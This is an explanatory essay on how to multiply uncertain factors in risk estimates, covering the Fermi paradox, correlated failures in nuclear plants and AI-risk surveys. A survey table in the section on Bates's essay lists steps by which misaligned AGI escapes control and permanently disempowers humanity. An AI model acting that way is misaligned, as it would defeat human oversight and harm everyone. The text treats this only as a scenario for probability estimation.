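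Distributions can also be updated on astronomical observations. If a search of 1,000 stars finds nothing, the mean number of civilisations in the galaxy (N) falls from 27 million to 2.5 million, while the chance that N is below 1 rises only from 52% to 53%. If the galaxy shows no sign that anyone has ever settled it, the mean falls to 0.072 and the chance rises to 99.6%. This second finding cuts the median fraction of planets with life from 0.64 to 3 × 10⁻³⁸ but leaves the median lifetime of a civilisation at about a million years, because nearly all of the adjustment falls on the factor with the widest distribution. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" therefore concludes that a silent sky is much better evidence that life rarely starts than that civilisations soon end, and rejects the idea that it is a warning of human extinction. Seven point estimates could not have produced this result, because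 values treated as certain cannot be updated on new evidence.

### The chance of crossing a threshold

Similar questions come up about hazards on Earth. In the invented example with a trigger, an escalation and a death toll, the mean is 1 million expected deaths a year. Suppose a regulator will tolerate the hazard only if she can be 90% sure that the true figure is below 2 million. The mean is well below that limit, but one of the eight equally likely combinations gives 5.8 million, so she can be only 87.5% sure and would not tolerate the hazard.

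Whether checking a risk threshold requires a distribution depends on how the threshold is written. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines risk tolerance as a level of risk that an organization, a regulator or society has decided in advance to accept. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI systems, would limit the risk from each component of a system, and defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. A regulator can check a limit on expected harm with means alone, if she can calculate them, but she needs the distribution to know how sure she can be that the limit holds.

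Some measures of risk are percentiles by definition. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) describes a method for companies that use AI in one stage of a longer process. The analyst gives each stage a distribution, chooses how the stages depend on one another, and simulates the whole process. In the paper's logistics example, one distribution represents people picking goods in a warehouse and another represents robots doing it. The simulation estimates quantities such as the time to failure and the *value at risk*, the loss that has only a small, stated chance of being exceeded. Two processes can have the same mean loss and very different values at risk, so a calculation with means could not replace the simulation.

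### What research is worth

An analyst can't tell from a mean which factor to study next. In one version of the invented example, the trigger is already fairly well understood. Its chance is 0.9% or 1.1% a year, the chance of escalation is 2% or 18%, and the values in each pair are equally likely. The death toll has a mean of 1 billion, and all three factors are independent. The expected toll is again 1 million deaths a year, so without further research the analyst supports the one-year treaty, which would itself result in 500,000 deaths.

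Suppose she could first learn the exact chance of a trigger. The expected toll would be either 900,000 or 1.1 million. She would sign the treaty in either case, so the information is worth nothing to her.

Learning the chance of escalation is more useful. If it is 18%, the expected toll is 1.8 million and she signs. If it is 2%, the expected toll is only 200,000, and she avoids a net loss of 300,000 by rejecting the treaty. The 2% case has a 50% chance of being true, so the information is worth 150,000 averted deaths on average. The two factors contribute equally to the product of means, so she could not tell from it that only one of them deserves research.

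Real studies can be wrong. If a study of escalation gives the right answer 80% of the time and reports the low value, there is still a 20% chance that the high one is true. The expected toll after this reassuring report is

0.8 × 200,000 + 0.2 × 1,800,000 = 520,000,

which is more than the treaty costs. She would sign whatever the study found, and so the study is worthless for this decision. With a study that is right 90% of the time, the figure after a low report is 360,000. She would then reject the treaty and save 140,000. Since she has a 50% chance of getting a low report, the study is worth 70,000 deaths on average.

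A wide distribution isn't enough to justify research either, because the value of studying an effect depends on whether the answer could change the decision. If the treaty cost only 100,000, she would sign even if she knew that escalation had a 2% chance, so a perfect study would be worth nothing. Bruns suggests roughly guessing the highest and lowest plausible size of every effect, then concentrating on those whose ranges include the largest numbers. That is a sensible way to find out what might matter, but it doesn't show whether studying those effects could change the decision.

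These calculations all required a distribution for each factor, but none required a simulation. With a dozen factors and a more complicated decision, simulation would probably be the easiest way to do them.

### Aversion to risk

Bruns also points out that some people want or need a safe option with a better worst case, even if its average outcome is worse. Their choices depend on more than a mean, but they don't necessarily need a distribution for every factor.

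In the original invented example, the death toll is equally likely to be 0.2 billion or 1.8 billion. Someone who measures harm by the *square* of the number of deaths would consider a catastrophe with 2 billion deaths four times as bad as one with 1 billion. The average of the squares is (0.04 + 3.24) ÷ 2 = 1.64, while the square of the mean is 1. Replacing the toll with its mean therefore leaves out 39% of the harm by this measure.

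For a single year, only the means of the trigger and escalation probabilities matter, as Howard's argument showed, so the person faces a 0.1% chance of catastrophe however unsure the analyst is about each probability. Risk aversion is therefore a reason to keep the distribution for the consequences. It is a reason to keep distributions for the probabilities only if the gamble repeats over many years, or if the person specifically dislikes being unsure of a probability and would pay to avoid it.

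### Replies from people who want the mean

In a comment responding to the advice in *CBA 301*, Vasco Grilo said he had run many Monte Carlo simulations but had mostly moved away from them. He wants to maximize expected welfare, so he thinks that in principle only the final expected value matters, if it accounts for everything relevant. He accepts that real models leave things out, but he thinks the remedy is to add the missing considerations to the estimate, which putting a range around it doesn't do. He does want to model uncertainty where it changes the mean, for instance when deciding how much weight to give a noisy study.

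For someone who aims to maximize expected welfare, as Grilo does, this rebuts the argument from risk aversion, and the argument from thresholds too unless a law or a funder imposes them. The argument from research still applies. Grilo's aim is a reason to rank options by their means, but one option is to study escalation first and then decide, and an analyst needs distributions to calculate the expected value of an option that involves learning.

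Bruns replied that audiences who care only about expected value are rare. He also finds that his spreadsheet template for simulations is less work than Grilo's method for avoiding them, and the template shows the mean as well as the interval. He adds that a range can include uncertainty about how well people will carry out a policy. If the result is good with an excellent team and poor with an average one, a client should know this before hiring anybody.

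Convenience is a fair argument for simulation. Grilo's method requires separating the calculation input by input, and a simulation doesn't. Running a simulation does require specifying the distributions and any dependence between them, but Grilo needs much of the same information to find his means.

Another commenter disagreed weakly with the word "never". He worried that it would discourage small organizations and people who are uncomfortable with mathematics from doing any analysis. He also thought that, for better or worse, readers mostly discuss and use the point estimate, so analysts should put more effort into it than into the range. Bruns agreed that he had overstated the rule. Elsewhere in the guide he says that he will present a point estimate if someone makes a good case that communication requires it. Before he had the template, he often defaulted to single numbers for very fast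 jobs.

### How sure a result looks

Much of this disagreement is about how readers will interpret the estimates. According to Bruns, typical policymakers will treat an expected value as nearly certain, or as a talking point with barely any analysis behind it. An interval is harder to misread in this way. One commenter on the guide thought that measures such as the value of further research, or the chance of choosing wrongly given what the decision-maker is willing to pay, were often more informative than an interval. Bruns replied that very few people in policy would understand them.

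But a distribution can look more rigorous than the evidence behind it. *Point estimates are fine for multiplication, lossy for division* argues that it is sometimes good for a crude method to reflect crude evidence. It says that estimates with intervals are more honest about uncertainty but risk encouraging overconfidence in the final distribution, though it agrees that intervals suit the Drake equation better. Readers may guess that "1 million deaths a year" is rough but take "a 12.5% chance of more than 2 million" as a measurement, even though it follows from a few made-up numbers.

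The analyst may also be unsure which formula is right. Bruns recommends giving each plausible method a weight and letting each run of the simulation choose one at random. He advises against averaging the methods because averaging destroys information and creates false certainty. Both approaches give the same expected value, which is 5,050 deaths a year if two methods that seem equally credible give 100 and 10,000. But random choice also shows that neither method gives a figure near 5,050. Random choice still can't represent a method that no one has thought of.

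### Many ways to split a 10% risk

If the spread of a result is informative, the analyst's choice of spread should matter. In a discussion of an essay by Bates that simulated the factors in a model of AI risk, a commenter named Ross showed that a single probability is compatible with very different distributions. Suppose a first draw selects an urn, a second draw takes a ball from it, and the overall chance that the ball is dangerous is 10%. The first draw could be equally likely to select an urn with a risk of 9.9% or one with a risk of 10.1%. The two urns could instead have risks of 1% and 19%, again with equal odds, or there could be a 90% chance of an urn with a risk of 0.1% and a 10% chance of one with a risk of 99.1%.

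In the last arrangement, the outcome is almost settled once the urn is chosen. If people can influence that choice, this arrangement is the best place to intervene. Someone might instead conclude that there is little point in trying to reduce the risk, but Ross objects that this assumes people can influence only the second draw.

His argument can be checked with numbers. The table compares an intervention that halves the odds of danger on the second draw (the chance of danger divided by the chance of safety) with one that guarantees the safer urn. Each entry is the reduction in the overall 10% risk, in percentage points.

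| Possible urns | Halve the odds on the second draw | Guarantee the safer urn |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1%, equally likely | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| 1% or 19%, equally likely | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.1% (nine times in ten) or 99.1% | 0.1 | 9.9 |

An intervention that halved the *probability* in whichever urn came up would remove 5 points in every row, so the distribution would make no difference for that intervention.

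Ross recommends spreading the probability over things that the intervention can't change, working out the intervention's effect in each case, and averaging the effects. The survey behind the AI model shows why this is hard. Suppose that a quarter of experts say there is almost no chance that a safe form of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) will be much harder to build than an unsafe one, and three-quarters say it is almost certain. This split might reflect a fact about the technology, which safety research can't alter, or a guess about who will be able to build such systems. If only well-funded companies can, they may find it easy to add a safety team, and if anyone can, many groups won't have one. A policy could change who gets access. The survey produces the same distribution on either reading, but it suggests that the work is futile only if the split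 reflects a fact about the technology.

A discovery can act on the split in the same way as an intervention. Someone who could inspect the urn before deciding whether to draw would gain almost nothing in the first row of the table and a great deal in the last. This value of information explains why distributions are so useful for the Fermi paradox. The factor with the widest distribution there is the rate at which life starts, which is the same kind of fact for every planet and which astronomers can learn about. A distribution over a probability that nobody can influence or investigate is no use to someone who faces the risk only once.

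### Simulated models of AI risk

The most detailed recent example of simulating a chain of factors is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a project led from the AI risk organization SaferAI. It models nine scenarios in which criminals or governments carry out cyberattacks with AI assistance, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model combines four factors to estimate the expected economic damage per year in dollars: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

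The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of probabilities, because an attack consists of several steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and all of them must succeed. For each step, experts estimate the probability that it works given that the previous one did. They make separate estimates for AI systems of different strength, measured by the hardest task a system can complete on two tests of hacking skill.

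Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom made these estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Each expert had to give 50 such sets of estimates for a single scenario. To cover all nine scenarios, the team had a language model play five different experts.

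They give two main reasons for running simulations. First, experts tend to report the value they think most likely, the mode, and combining modes across people and factors is statistically unsound. Fitting a distribution to each best guess and range avoids this. Second, each run picks one expert at random and draws all the factors from that person's distributions, so if an expert expects both many attackers and heavy damage, the two views enter the same run.

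This second choice can change the expected value. Suppose one expert expects 10 successful attacks a year at $1 million each, and another expects 30 at $3 million each. Their totals are $10 million and $90 million, which average $50 million. Averaging the experts' answers for each factor before multiplying gives 20 × $2 million, or $40 million. Murray and colleagues report simulated means but don't compare them with the product of means. If experts who give higher estimates for one factor also tend to give higher estimates for the others, the simulated mean will be higher. This advantage comes from keeping the experts separate and doesn't depend on random draws. If each expert's own factors are independent at a given level of AI skill, multiplying that expert's means and then averaging the nine products would give the same expected value as the simulation.

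The authors themselves multiply means in one part of their analysis. To estimate how much each factor contributes to the rise in risk, they compare the product of the factors' means with AI to the product without it, on a logarithmic scale.

The simulation shows how skewed the results are, which a product of means would hide. With the human experts' estimates, the mean total risk lies above the interquartile range (the middle half of the results), so more than three-quarters of the runs fall below the mean. A tail of rare, very damaging runs pulls the mean up, and this tail grows as the AI systems become more capable. The language model's estimates have a thinner tail and give a much smaller increase in risk, in some comparisons less than a tenth as large.

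The results also show how a carelessly chosen spread can distort the mean. In the scenarios for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected damage *fell* when attackers used the best AI systems of October 2025. One reason was that the language model expected the tools to cause attackers some trouble. Another was that it often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones in the no-AI baseline. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the mean of the fitted distribution is

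(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

Suppose the lowest value is 2, the most likely is 10, and the highest is 198. The mean is then 40. If the highest value is lowered to 30 and the other two stay the same, the mean drops to 12. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Other recent work on AI does not run a simulation because the inputs are missing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores different routes to the collapse of civilisation but offers no way to convert those scores into the probability of a catastrophe, which it says would take an explicit probabilistic model and supporting evidence. It adds that multiplying the quantities in its account of existential risk would be valid only if they were conditionally independent and their definitions matched. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which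 came out of a workshop on the subject, finds that scenarios for AI catastrophes have become increasingly sophisticated while methods for assigning probabilities to them remain limited. Researchers dispute both the values of the key factors and the structure of the scenarios. An analyst can represent the dispute over values with wide distributions, as Sandberg and colleagues did for the origin of life, but the dispute over structure is harder to represent because it includes disagreement about which factors to multiply.

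## Which single number should stand for a factor

Multiplying medians or modes instead of means can give a result far from the expected value, even if the factors are independent. This mistake is easy to make because a "best guess" may be any of the three.

### From a best guess to a mean

Vasco Grilo gives the example of a lognormal factor with a 5th percentile of 3 and a 95th percentile of 30, such as the number of years for which a successful project has an effect. Because the bell curve for its logarithm is symmetrical, the median is the *geometric mean* of the two percentiles, which for two numbers is the square root of their product:

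m = √(3 × 30) ≈ 9.5.

The percentiles are 3.29 standard deviations apart on the logarithmic scale, so

σ = ln(30 ÷ 3) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 0.70

and

mean = m × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 9.5 × 1.28 ≈ 12.1.

The mode, m × e^(−σ²), is about 5.8. The mean is higher than the median because multiplying the median by a given number changes it more than dividing it by the same number. Three times the median is 19 years above it, while a third of the median is only about 6 years below it.

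Someone with these beliefs could reasonably give a best guess of 6, 9 or 12. The choice may not matter much for one factor, but the differences compound. The table shows the result of multiplying five independent factors of this kind.

| Number entered for each factor | Value | Product of the five | Chance that the true product is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 5.8 | 6,600 | 94% |
| Median | 9.5 | 77,000 | 50% |
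| Mean | 12.1 | 262,000 | 22% |
| 95th percentile | 30 | 24,300,000 | about 0.01% |

Entering medians understates the expected value by a factor of about 3.4, and entering modes understates it by a factor of about 39. The product of the medians is still the median of the product, and the product of the modes is still its mode, but neither gives the expected number of deaths.

The error grows quickly as the factors become more uncertain, because the formula for the mean has σ² in its exponent. If a factor's 95th percentile is 100 times its 5th, rather than 10 times, its mean is 2.7 times its median, and using the medians of five such factors understates the expected value by a factor of 134. If the ratio is 1,000, the mean is 9 times the median, and using the five medians understates the expected value by a factor of about 61,000. Estimates of catastrophic risk often contain factors this uncertain.

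In the invented example, any number between a factor's two values is a median. The geometric mean of the two values, which is the natural counterpart of a lognormal median, is 0.6% for the trigger, 6% for the escalation and 0.6 billion for the death toll. Their product is 216,000 expected deaths a year instead of 1,000,000. An analyst who used the lower figure would wrongly reject the one-year treaty, which costs the equivalent of 500,000 deaths.

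Asking for percentiles and calculating the mean from them avoids the ambiguity of a best guess. The analyst can then multiply the means without running a simulation, but she still has to choose a shape for each distribution. Grilo's spreadsheet does the conversion for six common shapes. With percentiles of 3 and 30, the mean is 12.1 for a lognormal distribution and 12.3 for a log-uniform one, but 16.5 for a normal or uniform distribution. When five such factors are multiplied, switching from the lognormal to one of the symmetrical shapes makes the result 4.7 times as large, which is a bigger difference than the error from entering medians.

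### Pessimistic values for every factor

An analyst who wants to be cautious may enter a high percentile for every factor. In the last row of the table, the product of five 95th percentiles is 24.3 million, but the 95th percentile of the true product is about 1 million.

Independent factors are seldom all high together, as Grilo's ranges showed. If the logarithms of n independent lognormal factors each have standard deviation σ, the logarithm of their product has standard deviation σ√n, so the product's 95th percentile is e^(1.645σ√n) times its median. Multiplying the separate 95th percentiles gives e^(1.645σn) times the median, as though the standard deviations added up. With two factors, the product has a 1% chance of exceeding this figure, rather than 5%. With three, the chance is about 1 in 460, and with five, about 1 in 8,500.

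This makes comparisons between hazards unfair. If one analyst describes a hazard with two factors and another describes a similar hazard with five, the second will look much worse under this method, even if the two distributions of total harm are identical. Splitting one step into several can also raise a "pessimistic" estimate without any new information. An analyst who wanted the true 95th percentile of a product of five equally wide lognormal factors would have to enter roughly the 77th percentile of each.

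High percentiles aren't always cautious, either. If a lognormal factor's 95th percentile is more than about 50,000 times its 5th, its mean is above its 95th percentile. Someone who entered the 95th percentile for such a factor, thinking it a cautious choice, would understate the expected harm.

### Probabilities above 100%

Another problem is that lognormal distributions have no upper limit, so they can produce impossible values above 1 when the factor is a probability. *Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis* (Collier and Reistle, 2024) describes five conditions under which the simulated mean of a spacecraft risk model can differ from its point estimate. One is *truncation*, which means cutting off the part of a distribution that contains impossible values.

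The two NASA engineers consider a lognormal failure probability with a mean of 0.5 and an *error factor* (the 95th percentile divided by the median) of 5. Some random draws from this distribution are greater than 1. Simulation software may discard these draws and redraw, or it may cut the curve off at 1 and rescale the rest. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, and both reduce the mean from 0.5 to 0.33.

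Collier and Reistle say that truncation removes the top 24% of the distribution. That figure is too high, because a lognormal distribution with this mean and error factor has a median of 0.31 and only about a 12% chance of exceeding 1. The 24% figure would be correct if the median were 0.5, so they may have confused the mean with the median at that step. Their truncated mean of 0.33 is correct.

If three independent steps all have this distribution, the product of the intended means is 12.5%, but a simulation will give about 3.6%. The difference arises because the software has replaced the analyst's distributions with different ones, and the product rule still holds for the means of those. She might mistake the lower result for a correction of an error in the point estimate, but if she believes that each step has a mean probability of 50%, the answer is 12.5%.

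Cutting off even a small part of the upper tail can noticeably lower the mean, because the tail contains the largest values. The lognormal escalation probability from earlier, with a median of 10% and a 95th percentile of 100%, has an untruncated mean of about 27%. Removing the top 5% lowers the mean to about 17%. Collier and Reistle advise against using a distribution for a probability if it will often need truncation. With a beta distribution, an analyst can set the mean she intends without truncation.

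### A survey about AI risk

A disagreement about averages led to two very different estimates of AI risk from the same survey. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates used the resampling method from the Fermi paradox paper to estimate the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), if built, will escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe.

Bates, whose background is in health economics, wrote the essay for a Future Fund contest. The fund put the risk at about 15% and said that a figure such as 3% would make it change direction. The essay later won a $25,000 third prize in an Open Philanthropy contest, whose judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

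The survey had 42 respondents, recruited from online communities interested in AI risk, and 14 of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming the previous steps had happened. Bates adapted the steps from a model by Joseph Carlsmith. "Aligned" AI here means AI whose goals fit what people want.

| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
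| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive to use | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI encounters inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity permanently | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

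Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each multiplying six answers drawn separately from random respondents. Just over half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. The simple mean of the results was 9.65%, but Bates's headline figure was the geometric mean of the odds, 1.6%.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.25. To find the geometric mean of the odds for n probabilities, an analyst converts each probability p to odds p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, and takes the nth root. She then converts the result, o, back to a probability with o/(1 + o).

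Bates explained the low result by noting that high and low draws don't cancel out when probabilities are multiplied. If four steps each have a 60% chance and a fifth has a 10% chance, their product is about 1%. Even if the sixth and last step is certain, the product stays at about 1%, because no probability can exceed 100% to make up for the low one.

This correctly explains why most of the simulated results are low, but it doesn't show that the mean should fall. Suppose there are only two steps, and that half of the respondents answer 10% to each question and half answer 90%. Drawing the answers separately gives four equally likely products: 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of them are well below 25%, the product of the two average answers of 50%, but the simple mean of all four is still exactly 25%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 12.5%, so the whole fall here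 comes from the choice of average at the end.

### Why the survey gave both 18.7% and 9.65%

Each simulation drew the six answers separately, so the simple mean of the results should match the product of the simple means for the six questions, apart from random error. It was only about half the product of the averages in the table, because Bates had calculated those averages, too, using the geometric mean of the odds.

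One reader worked out that simple means would give the same figure as the simulation. Bates tried this and got 9.74%, and attributed the small difference to questions that some respondents left blank.

| Method | Geometric mean of the odds | Simple mean |
|---|---|---|
| Average the answers to each question, then multiply | 18.7% | 9.74% |
| Multiply random combinations of answers, then average | 1.6% | 9.65% |

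The geometric mean of the odds can give a higher or lower probability than the simple mean. If three people answer 50%, 99% and 99%, the simple mean is 83%, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 96%. If they answer 50%, 1% and 1%, the two figures are 17% and 4%. When most answers are close to 0% or 100%, the method moves the average towards that end. It therefore raised the averages for the separate questions, where many answers were high, and reduced the final average, because most of the simulated products were low.

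With simple means in both places, the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% practically disappears, so it doesn't measure how much people overestimate risk by ignoring uncertainty. Bates admitted switching methods partway through the first calculation, by multiplying the averages for the steps rather than averaging everyone's final estimates, and said this was deliberate because other people did the same. The comparison does show that multiplying *these* averages is unreliable, which is a good reason to use simple means.

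### Betting on an uncertain probability

The contest asked for probabilities that could serve as fair betting odds, and several readers objected that 1.6% could not. The commenter Ross gave an example with two coins. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads. A player wins if both coins land heads, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%.

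By Howard's argument, the probability to bet on is the simple mean, 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Ross then imagined a button that pays the player $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. At 25%, the button is worth

0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5.

At 9%, it would appear to lose the player about $11, so someone who trusted that figure would refuse a profitable bet.

Geometric means also don't add up correctly across mutually exclusive outcomes. Suppose a catastrophe can happen by route A or route B, but not both. In one world, route A has a 1% chance and route B has a 49% chance, and in an equally likely world the figures are reversed. The chance of a catastrophe is 50% in either world. Simple means give 25% for each route, which add up to 50%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9% for each route, which add up to only 18%.

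Bates's own distribution is also incompatible with an overall probability of 1.6%. If there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, that possibility alone contributes at least 5% × 50%, or 2.5%, to the overall probability, and the remaining possibilities can only add to this.

Bates agreed that the simple mean was better for the coins but didn't think there was a principled reason to prefer it for the survey. Bates thought the distribution was what mattered and that both averages only summarized it, and had only a weak preference for the geometric mean. Bates saw the question as whether the simulated results were still more like people's forecasts or had become more like possible outcomes.

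Bates illustrated the danger of averages with a shop that orders trousers for the average number of human legs, 1.97, and can't sell them. Trousers for 1.97 legs fit nobody, but the expected payoff of a bet does depend on the average probability. The example supports Bates's view that funders might need different strategies for high-risk and low-risk worlds, but not the use of 1.6% in place of 9.65%.

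### Pooling other people's forecasts

Geometric averages are better justified for combining several people's forecasts. One advantage is that they treat extreme probabilities as strong claims. A simple mean hardly distinguishes a forecast of 99% from one of 99.99%, although the second implies a hundred times smaller chance that the event won't happen. If two other forecasters say 50% and 99%, changing the third forecast from 99% to 99.99% raises the simple mean only from 82.7% to 83%, but it raises the geometric mean of the odds from the equivalent of 95.5% to 99%.

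Another advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether the forecasts are combined before or after the forecasters see new evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 90%. Both then see evidence that is nine times as likely to appear if the event is going to happen as if it isn't, so each multiplies their odds by nine. Their probabilities become 50% and 98.8%, and pooling those odds geometrically gives 90%. Pooling the original forecasts the same way gives 50%, which the evidence then raises to 90%. The simple mean of the updated forecasts is only 74%.

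This seems to count against simple means in general, but it doesn't affect a person who is averaging over her own uncertainty. If she thinks that the chance of the event is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the evidence also makes the second possibility more credible. Its weight rises from 50% to 82%, so her new probability is

0.18 × 50% + 0.82 × 98.8% = 90%.

The simple mean gave the wrong answer for the two forecasters because it kept giving each of them half of the weight.

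Defenders of geometric pooling also cite two large comparisons in which it predicted events better than simple means or medians. These results are a good reason to use it as a default for combining forecasts from people who have considered all the evidence. But one of its advocates recommends the simple mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. At most one of such models is right, and an analyst should weight each model's result by its probability of being right.

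Both methods can be oversensitive to a few unusual answers. If nine people give a risk of 0.1% and a tenth gives 90%, the simple mean is 9.1%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.25%. But a single answer of 0% would make the geometric result zero regardless of the other answers. Bates avoided this by changing answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, so a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%. Very low answers still had a large effect. When Bates reran the simulation without the lowest tenth of the answers, the headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

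An analyst can use both kinds of average in the same calculation. Ross suggested pooling the experts' estimates of each factor geometrically, building a distribution around the pooled estimates, and then using the simple mean of the final result for decisions. Suppose three experts estimate a probability at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Their geometric pool is about 1%. If an analyst adopts this as her median but thinks the truth could easily be ten times higher or lower, she might use a lognormal distribution with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.1% and 10%. Its mean, which reflects her remaining doubt as well as the pooled estimate, is 2.7%, and she should use that probability when betting.

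The case for geometric pooling doesn't justify the 1.6% figure either. Bates also asked the respondents directly for the overall probability of an out-of-control AI catastrophe, and the geometric mean of the odds for those answers was 23.2%. Each of those answers was one person's forecast of the event itself, whereas the 5,000 simulated estimates mostly combined answers from different people and treated each person's answers as unrelated to one another. If the aim is to pool the community's forecasts geometrically, 23.2% is the more natural result.

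Bates's answer was that most of the respondents were wrong, because they had each given a single probability for each step without allowing for uncertainty about it. This could be true if their answers were modes. Suppose a respondent thinks that the chance of a step is most likely 90%, but that there is a one-in-five possibility that it is only 10%. If she reports the mode for six such steps, the product is 53%. Her mean for each step is

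0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%,

and six of those multiply to only 16%. Here the most likely values *overstate* the risk, whereas the modes of lognormal factors understate it. If she had instead reported the odds at which she would bet on each step, her answers would already have been means and would have needed no correction.

The survey doesn't show which kind of answer people gave. Disagreement among 42 respondents doesn't measure how uncertain any one of them was, and Bates didn't let them enter distributions. Some respondents said this kept them from answering accurately, in some cases because their beliefs had two peaks.

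## When the factors depend on one another

An analyst who enters the true mean for every factor can still get the wrong expected value if the factors tend to be high or low together, as may often happen with catastrophes. For example, political tensions that make a crisis more likely could also make it harder to contain, so an analyst who underestimates the tensions would set both factors too low.

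### The term that the product of means leaves out

Written as a formula, the definition of covariance is

Cov(X, Y) = E[(X − E[X]) × (Y − E[Y])].

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and linearity of expectation allows the analyst to average each one separately. Because E[X] and E[Y] are fixed numbers, the last three terms all have the size E[X] × E[Y]. Two have a minus sign and one has a plus sign, which leaves

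Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X] × E[Y],

and therefore

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

The covariance is the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations. If c is again a factor's standard deviation divided by its mean, the equation becomes

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] × (1 + ρ × c_X × c_Y).

Dependence therefore matters only if both factors are fairly uncertain. If each factor's standard deviation is a tenth of its mean, even a perfect correlation changes the result by 1%. In the invented example, each standard deviation is 0.8 times the mean, so a perfect correlation between two factors changes the result by 64%.

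Suppose that the chance of a trigger and the chance of escalation in that example are always both high or both low. The yearly chance that both events happen is then either 0.2% × 2% = 0.004% or 1.8% × 18% = 0.324%, with an average of 0.164% rather than 0.1%. If the two factors instead always move in opposite directions, perhaps because leaders who face frequent crises get better at handling them, the yearly chance of both events is 0.036% either way. The table shows how this changes the expected number of deaths.

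| How the factors are related | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| All three independent | 1,000,000 |
| Trigger and escalation move together, death toll independent | 1,640,000 |
| Trigger and escalation move in opposite directions, death toll independent | 360,000 |
| All three move together | 2,920,000 |

Each of the three factors has the same mean in every row. The one-year treaty, which would lead to 500,000 deaths, is worth signing in three of the rows but not when trigger and escalation move in opposite directions.

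With three factors there are more terms. Let x, y and z be the factors' distances from their means, as fractions of those means, so that x is 0.8 when the first factor is 80% above its mean. The product of the means then has to be multiplied by

1 + E[xy] + E[xz] + E[yz] + E[xyz].

When all three factors move together, each pair adds 0.64. The last term is zero because 0.8³ and (−0.8)³ cancel out, so the total is 1 + 3 × 0.64 = 2.92. In the earlier case, where any two factors were independent but the third depended on both, the three pairs added nothing and the last term was 0.512, so the mean was 1,512,000.

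### One uncertain number used twice

The strongest dependence arises when X and Y are the same quantity. The covariance is then the variance, and

E[X²] = E[X]² + Var(X).

This happens routinely in nuclear plant models. Suppose a plant has two identical valves and the system fails only if neither opens. The engineers have one set of data for this type of valve, so they use one uncertain failure probability for both. If it is too low for one valve, it is too low for the other. The valves may still fail independently given the true probability, meaning that if the engineers knew it, they would learn nothing about one valve from the failure of the other.

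Apostolakis and Kaplan described this dependence in 1981. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based an appendix to its 2009 *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* on their paper. The appendix calls the dependence "epistemic correlation", and engineers also call it *state-of-knowledge correlation*. In the appendix's example, which uses data from the 1981 paper, each valve has a mean failure probability of 0.15%. Squaring this gives about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ for a failure of both valves, but the correct mean is 6.0 × 10⁻⁶.

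Deng makes the same comparison for pairs of motor-driven pumps and pairs of emergency diesel generators. Collier and Reistle make it for two spacecraft components whose failure probability has a lognormal distribution with a mean of 0.10 and an error factor of 5.

| Two identical components | Mean probability that both fail | Product of the means | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valves (NRC) | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 |
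| Pumps (Deng) | 5.81 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.94 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.0 |
| Diesel generators (Deng) | 5.32 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.62 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 |
| Spacecraft components (Collier and Reistle) | 0.026 | 0.01 | 2.6 |

The ratio is 1 + c², so it depends on how uncertain the failure probability is, not on how large it is. Diesel generators fail far more often than pumps, but engineers know the generators' failure rate more precisely. The standard deviation is about 0.7 times the mean for the generators and 1.4 times for the pumps.

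The error grows as backup pumps are added. With three pumps, Deng's mean probability that all fail is 4.05 × 10⁻¹¹, fifteen times the product of the three means. By the same formula, the ratio for four pumps would be 105. An engineer who ignores the correlation will therefore overestimate how much safety each additional pump provides.

The mistake matters for regulation because the NRC recommends comparing the mean of a plant's calculated risk with the safety limits. The industry's standard for risk models has three grades. At the lowest grade, engineers may use the point estimate. At the middle grade, they must calculate a mean but may ignore the correlation if they show that it is insignificant in that case. At the highest grade, they must always include the correlation.

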